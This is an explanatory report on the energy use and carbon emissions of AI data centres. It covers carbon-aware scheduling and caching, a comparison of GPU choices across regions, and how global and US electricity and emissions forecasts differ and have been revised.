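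*LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (Ezeani, Friday and colleagues, 2026) includes a UK study by Sufiyan Ul Rehman that scheduled training jobs of 30 to 240 minutes using current and forecast carbon intensity on the British grid, giving less weight to hours further ahead. Emissions fell by 28–34% under realistic conditions and by more than 50% in the best cases. The abstract doesn't state the baseline, so the savings are hard to compare with those from CATS. The study's machine-learning scheduler beat a simple scoring rule in only 45–50% of tests, so a planner could start with the simple rule.

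The saving for a whole service depends on how much of its work can wait. Li and colleagues report that offline work took up an average of 21% of capacity in one commercial AI service and 45% in another. If shifting cuts the emissions of that work by 30%, and emissions are proportional to the capacity used, the services' total emissions fall by about 6% and 14%.

Shifting work to cleaner hours also requires spare GPUs in those hours. An extra GPU with embodied emissions of 120 kilograms and a five-year life adds 24 kilograms a year. A GPU that draws 300 watts all year in California causes 689 kilograms of emissions. Cutting that by 2% would avoid 14 kilograms, which is less than the extra GPU adds. A 30% cut would avoid 207 kilograms, easily enough to justify the extra GPU.

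### Carbon-aware caching

Live services can also adjust how much of the KV cache they store. Keeping the cache of old conversations on solid-state drives saves prefill energy, but making the drives causes emissions. In *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3 70B on four L40 GPUs and 16 terabytes of storage. The cache cut emissions by 7.5% on a Midwestern US grid at 485 g/kWh, but raised them by 16.5% in France at 33 g/kWh.

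If the server runs all the time, these two results imply that it draws about 1.2 kilowatts and that the cache saves roughly 9% of its energy. The cache would then reduce emissions on any grid that emits more than about 96 g/kWh. That threshold depends on the drives' embodied emissions, which Tian and colleagues put at 480 kilograms. Using Li and colleagues' figure per gigabyte would raise those emissions to 1,760 kilograms and the threshold to about 350 g/kWh, the US average. The saving in the Midwest would shrink to about 3%.

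The group's system, GreenCache, changes the size of the cache every hour, using forecasts of traffic and carbon intensity. It reduced emissions in France by 15.1% on average. If that is relative to the full 16-terabyte cache, it only brings emissions back to about the level of a server with no cache, though users still get faster answers. The method also assumes that somebody else can use the storage the service gives up. If a company buys its own drives, shrinking the cache doesn't reduce their embodied emissions.

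### Two chips and two regions

Suppose a company can run a service in Québec or California, using either an old GPU it already owns or a new one it would have to buy. The old GPU would draw an average of 250 watts and the new one 200, including the building's overhead (invented figures). The new GPU has embodied emissions of 120 kilograms, or 24 kilograms a year over five years.

| | Québec, 31 g/kWh | California, 262 g/kWh |
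|---|---|---|
| Old GPU | 68 kg a year | 574 kg a year |
| New GPU | 78 kg a year | 483 kg a year |

Errors in the estimates are very unlikely to change the ranking of the regions. If both power forecasts are three times too low, Québec still has far lower emissions. The two regions would have equal emissions only if California's carbon intensity had been overestimated more than eightfold relative to Québec's. Errors in carbon intensity data are rarely that large, although using marginal instead of average rates could change the result.

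In California, the new GPU is better unless it draws at least 20% more power than forecast. WattGPU's median error for live serving on an unfamiliar chip was 13.5%, and an error of that size in only one of the two GPUs' forecasts wouldn't change the ranking. But if the new GPU drew 13.5% more than forecast and the old one 13.5% less, the old one would be better. The company could rent the new GPU for a day and measure its power draw before buying.

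In Québec, the old GPU emits only 10 kilograms a year less than the new one. This difference disappears if the new GPU's embodied emissions are 26.6 kilograms instead of 120, or if both GPUs draw 1.8 times as much power as forecast. An error in the power forecast can reverse the ranking even if it affects both GPUs equally, because it changes the emissions from electricity but not those from manufacturing. The company might as well choose between them on cost or speed.

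## Long-range forecasts for power supply and climate targets

Power stations and transmission lines take years to build and last for decades, whereas a company that buys the wrong GPU can replace it within a few years. Technology companies use multi-year forecasts when they sign power contracts and set emission targets. Utilities use them to decide which plants and lines to build and which old plants to close, and governments use them to judge whether national climate targets are still achievable.

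### Chips, sites or use

A forecaster can estimate how many AI servers manufacturers will ship and multiply that number by the power each one draws and by the PUE. The IEA called near-term server shipments a "key input" to its 2025 projection, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. Factories can make only so many chips, which keeps such a forecast realistic for the next few years. But shipments don't show where the servers will go, so they are a poor basis for planning a power line or calculating emissions.

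In November 2026, Xie, Bistline and colleagues added up the AI data centres that companies had built or announced around the world, in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. Announced projects have the advantage of a location, but companies cancel some of them and haven't yet announced others.

Forecasts based on how people are expected to use AI extend the planner's calculation for one service to the whole world, so they depend most on guesses. Chen and colleagues, whose tool ranks cloud regions, also made a global forecast from the number and size of future training runs.

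| Forecast | Main starting point | What it covers | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Server shipments in the near term | All data centres | 950 |
| Xie and colleagues | Existing and announced sites | AI-oriented data centres | about 250 |
| Chen and colleagues | Training runs | AI, including energy use outside data centres | 7 to 1,436 |

### The IEA's projection

In the IEA's central projection, data centre electricity use grows about 14% a year, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Its previous report put the 2030 figure at 945, as *The IEA Weighs in* notes. Electricity use grew 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA also expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. If the total kept growing at 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 terawatt-hours in 2030.

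The IEA expects bottlenecks to limit growth in the next few years, with more room for growth later. It also warns that growth depends on what investors expect to earn. Five large technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects a further 75% increase in 2026. A forecast that assumes this spending continues could be far too high if investors lose confidence.

Converting the projection to emissions adds further uncertainty. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* estimates that data centres caused at least 170 million tonnes of CO2e in 2025, ignoring any certificates their owners bought. That is about 350 g/kWh. At the same intensity, the projected 950 terawatt-hours would cause 333 million tonnes, but if intensity fell by 5% a year for five years, they would cause about 258 million.

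Embodied emissions make the totals even harder to compare. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists estimates of data centres' emissions around 2020 that range from 38 to 330 million tonnes, depending on what each study counts and whether it includes embodied emissions. The paper's economic model of the climate starts from 220 million tonnes, embodied emissions included, and uses this as the figure for AI, although most data-centre work in 2020 had nothing to do with AI. Xie and colleagues put the emissions from running AI data centres at only 20.4 million tonnes in 2024. Embodied emissions can't plausibly explain a tenfold gap, so the model's starting point is probably much too high.

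### A forecast from announced sites

Xie and colleagues compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from public records. They used signs such as liquid cooling and high power per rack to identify the ones built for AI, giving doubtful cases less weight. For each site, they calculated:

**yearly electricity = power capacity × 8,760 hours × completion factor × start-up factor × load factor × PUE**

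The completion factor allows for projects that companies may not finish, and the start-up factor allows for the time a new site takes to fill up. PUE applies only when the capacity figure covers just the computing equipment. A hypothetical 500-megawatt project with a completion factor of 0.6, a load factor of 0.7 and a PUE of 1.2 would add 0.74 terawatt-hours to the forecast in the first year of a three-year start-up. It would use 5.26 terawatt-hours if it ran at full capacity all year.

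The researchers then multiplied electricity by the expected carbon intensity of each local grid, or of the site's own generators where it had them. Their estimate for 2024 is 57 terawatt-hours and 20.4 million tonnes. All three scenarios for 2030 assume the same data centres using about 250 terawatt-hours and differ only in how quickly the grids become cleaner:

| Scenario for 2030 | Emissions (million tonnes CO2e) | Countries and US states with falling emissions, out of 80 |
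|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 68.7 | 6 |
| National climate pledges | 53.6 | 17 |
| Net zero by 2050 | 48.3 | 32 |

The published 90% range for current policies is 60.8 to 73.9 million tonnes. This is surprisingly narrow for a forecast of such a fast-growing industry, and it leaves out several large sources of error. The simulation keeps the carbon intensity of every grid fixed, doesn't vary which sites count as AI data centres, and can't include unannounced sites. The results for both of the other scenarios fall outside the range.

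The forecast also depends heavily on a few projects. Four US campuses account for 10.1 of the 48.5 gigawatts expected in 2030, so the total would fall by about a fifth if none of them opened. Dividing electricity use by capacity gives an average utilization of 47% in 2024 and 59% in 2030. If utilization stayed at 47%, electricity use in 2030 would be about 200 terawatt-hours.

On-site gas generation has the largest effect on emissions after growth. Developers who can't get a grid connection in time install their own gas turbines, and Xie and colleagues expect on-site sources to supply 20% of the electricity for US AI data centres by 2030. In Texas, a cleaner grid alone would cut the data centres' 2030 emissions from about 17 million tonnes to 10 million, but on-site generation would raise them to 16 million. The effect is probably larger, since the study leaves out emissions from producing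 and transporting the gas.

### How one forecast gets 7 to 1,436 terawatt-hours

Chen and colleagues fitted a formula to 26 models with known or estimated training energy:

**training energy (kWh) = 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ × parameters^0.878**

Doubling a model's size therefore raises its training energy by a factor of 1.84. They combined the formula with four sets of assumptions about the future:

| Scenario | Yearly growth in model size | Yearly cut in energy from better hardware | Large training runs a year | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) |
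|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 10% | 20 | 1,436 |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 12 | 134 |
| High efficiency | 30% | 30% | 8 | 24 |
| Green AI | 20% | 35% | 5 | 7 |

Over five years, the difference in model growth between the top and bottom rows changes the result by a factor of 9.4. Hardware contributes a factor of 5.1 and the number of runs a factor of 4. Their product is about 190, which accounts for nearly all of the gap.

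Three more multipliers scale all four forecasts. Chen and colleagues assume that inference uses 50 times as much energy as training, that PUE is 1.3, and that AI causes ten times as much energy use in total as its data centres consume. Each kilowatt-hour of training becomes 51 × 1.3 × 10, or 663, kilowatt-hours in the forecast. Changing only the inference and tenfold multipliers can put the moderate scenario anywhere between 28 and 530 terawatt-hours.

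The inference multiplier looks too high. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that inference uses about ten times as much computing power as the final training runs, and a ratio of 10 would reduce the baseline to 310 terawatt-hours. The two lowest scenarios are probably already too low, because Xie and colleagues estimate that AI data centres used 57 terawatt-hours in 2024. The range is too wide for a utility to plan with, and is mainly useful for showing which assumptions need more precise estimates.

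### What 403 US data centres emitted

Forecasts need a reliable starting point, but the most detailed one for the United States changed substantially within a year. A research group led from Harvard estimated the electricity use of 403 hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, from May 2024 to April 2025. Its draft paper, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), gave the widely quoted early figures of over 52 million tons of CO2 and a carbon intensity 52% above the national average. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) reports that the article published in *Nature Sustainability* in November gives only about half those emissions.

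| Version | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes CO2) | Intensity compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 draft | 2.1% of US use | over 52 | 52% higher |
| June 2026 revision | 68–99 | 37–54 | 48% higher |
| November 2026 article | 68–99 | 21–31 | about 15% lower |

The last percentage follows from the central figures in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026), which are 25.7 million tonnes of emissions from 82 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is 313 g/kWh, compared with a national average of about 370 g/kWh.

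The electricity estimate didn't change between June and November, so the correction must have come from the carbon intensity. The June revision, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), gives the PJM grid an intensity of 535 g/kWh, although coal supplied only 14% of its electricity and gas 46%. Even at high emission rates of 1,000 g/kWh for coal and 450 for gas, that mix would emit less than 350 g/kWh. The revision also calls PJM's value a "combustion" intensity, so the drafts seem to have applied the emission rate of fuel-burning plants to all the electricity, including nuclear and wind power. Multiplying 535 by the 60% fossil share gives a much more plausible 321 g/kWh.

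The electricity figure of about 82 terawatt-hours assumes that 403 sites, with an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, run at 58% of capacity for 8,760 hours. The researchers couldn't observe the 58%, and varying it from 48% to 70% produces the whole range of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. They had enough data for only 403 of the 675 sites they identified, and they estimate that those 403 account for 56–82% of US hyperscale electricity use.

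These sites do many kinds of work besides AI, so the survey can't directly test a forecast for AI alone, but it does give a sense of scale. Xie and colleagues expect US AI data centres to emit 50 million tonnes in 2030, about twice what all 403 sites emitted in the survey year.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In the 2010s, many forecasts of data-centre electricity use were too high because they extended the rapid growth of the early 2000s. A 2020 study in *Science*, described in UC Santa Barbara's *The World's Data Plan*, found that use had stayed roughly flat for a decade while demand for data soared. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* explains that extrapolation included the growth in computing but missed the gains in efficiency. One of those gains came from companies moving their work to large sites with much better cooling.

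Companies have already made most of the energy savings available from moving computing out of their own server rooms. Those rooms used over 60% of server electricity in 2014 but only about 10% by 2023, according to Guidi and colleagues.

Anyone who extended the flat trend of the 2010s would have made the opposite mistake and forecast too little energy use. Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) reports that Eric Masanet, who led the *Science* study, expected efficiency gains to last only several more years and warned of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade". An earlier study put US hyperscale use at 23 terawatt-hours in 2018, compared with 82 in the new survey. Some of the increase may reflect different methods, but the demand for AI services was real, and a forecast based on past trends could not have included it.

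Duplicate connection requests can also inflate utilities' forecasts. A developer who hasn't chosen a site may ask several utilities to connect the same planned data centre, and each utility counts the full amount. Suppose utilities in a region receive requests for 12 gigawatts (all figures invented). If each project appears three times on average, the requests represent only 4 gigawatts of distinct projects. If developers build half of them, the need falls to 2 gigawatts, and at 60% load the average demand is 1.2 gigawatts, a tenth of the amount requested.

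Requiring a large deposit or proof that the developer owns the land would discourage speculative requests. Xie and colleagues merge records that refer to the same campus, but a developer's applications for two different plots can still look like two projects.

### Do high forecasts cause emissions?

A high forecast can help cause the emissions it predicts. If a utility expects new data centres, it may postpone closing a coal plant, which then keeps emitting even if the data centres are never built.

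How much this matters depends on how often the plant runs. A hypothetical 500-megawatt coal plant that emits 900 g of CO2 per kWh and runs at half its capacity emits about 2 million tonnes a year. If demand doesn't rise, its output replaces other electricity. If that electricity would have come from gas plants emitting 400 g/kWh, the net increase is 1.1 million tonnes. If the utility keeps the coal plant only as a reserve and runs it at 5% of capacity, the net increase is about 0.11 million tonnes. The argument is therefore convincing for plants in regular use and much weaker for reserves.

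Building power plants also causes emissions, known as embodied emissions. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025) modelled the PJM grid with high demand and with an "AI bust", in which data-centre expansion stops. Embodied emissions were 109 million tonnes in the bust and about 204 million with high demand. Building for high demand before a bust would therefore cause up to 95 million tonnes of unnecessary emissions. But 62% of the embodied emissions came from solar panels, which could still replace fossil power after a bust. An unneeded gas plant would reduce emissions only if it replaced coal.

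Utilities argue for building early because waiting can also raise emissions. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to Xie and colleagues. US electricity demand is also picking up after a decade of slow growth, and the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts an increase of close to 2% a year until 2030. If the lines aren't ready, developers turn to on-site gas. In Tennessee, this raises the carbon intensity of AI data centres from the grid's 330 g/kWh to 512 g/kWh.

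This is a good argument for building transmission lines and clean power early, since other customers can use them if the data centres don't come. It is a much weaker argument for building new gas plants or keeping coal plants in regular use. Many US utilities also earn a regulated return on what they build, which gives them a reason to accept high forecasts, and their other customers may have to pay if those forecasts are too high. Edwards reports that in November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that, according to its supporters, would make data centres pay more of the cost of power and grid upgrades. The bill still needs House approval.

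### National projections

Projections for the United States differ even more than global projections, partly because they count different things. The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* describes a 2025 study that projected US AI servers would emit 24 to 44 million tonnes a year by 2030. The researchers compared this to the emissions of 5 to 10 million cars, but some reports apparently gave the 24 million tonnes as 24 million cars.

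*US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a much higher projection from the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The projection includes only emissions from the US power sector. Mexico emits more than 400 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If the electricity came from efficient gas plants, which emit 400 g of CO2 per kWh, US AI data centres would have to use over 1,000 terawatt-hours to emit that much. That is more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. The projection must assume far more construction, much dirtier electricity or both, so it is better treated as an extreme case than as a central forecast.

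A total over several years can also be mistaken for an annual figure. In *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, Feldscher (2026) writes of "hundreds of millions of tons" in the years to come. This could be consistent with Xie and colleagues' forecast of 50 million tonnes from US AI data centres in 2030. If emissions rose to that level in a straight line from their 2024 estimate of 14 million tonnes, the total for 2024 through 2030 would be about 225 million tonnes.

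When one sector's emissions grow, governments need deeper cuts from other sectors to meet their climate targets. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Data Crunch* estimates that US electricity users other than data centres would have to increase their emission cuts by 60% to meet the 2035 target the US submitted in 2024. The group campaigns against data-centre growth, and the 60% figure is only as reliable as the demand forecast behind it.

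### When a company's forecast fails

Whether a company can keep a promise to cut its total emissions depends partly on how much electricity it will use. Suppose a company used 10 terawatt-hours in 2022 at a carbon intensity of 350 g/kWh, which caused 3.5 million tonnes of emissions. It promised to halve its emissions by 2030 and expected to use 15 terawatt-hours by then. To keep the promise, it would have to lower its carbon intensity to about 117 g/kWh.

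Suppose its electricity use grows to 34 terawatt-hours instead. Even if the company reaches 117 g/kWh as planned, it would emit almost 4 million tonnes, 13% more than at the start. To meet the original target, it would need to reach 51 g/kWh.

The company is invented, but the growth rate comes from a report by an advocacy group, Climate Action Against Disinformation. WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) relates the report's findings that the largest technology companies are missing their climate goals and that their electricity use rose by 240% between 2022 and 2025. That would be about 50% a year, three times the growth the IEA reports for all data centres in 2025, so the percentage may be too high. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute also says the AI sector is unlikely to meet its 2030 net-zero ambitions without coordinated action. Even in its best case,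 offsetting the remaining emissions might take the equivalent of 28 gigawatts of wind power or 43 of solar.

A company in this position can buy more clean power, delay some of its data centres or weaken the target. It can also switch to a target per unit of computing, which it could meet while its total emissions keep rising. Outsiders can tell these responses apart only if the company publishes the electricity forecast behind its target and updates it each year. The voluntary pledge that WGAU reports from the UN climate talks in November 2026 is for companies to be more open about the power they use and the emissions they cause, so a company could honour it without publishing its forecast.
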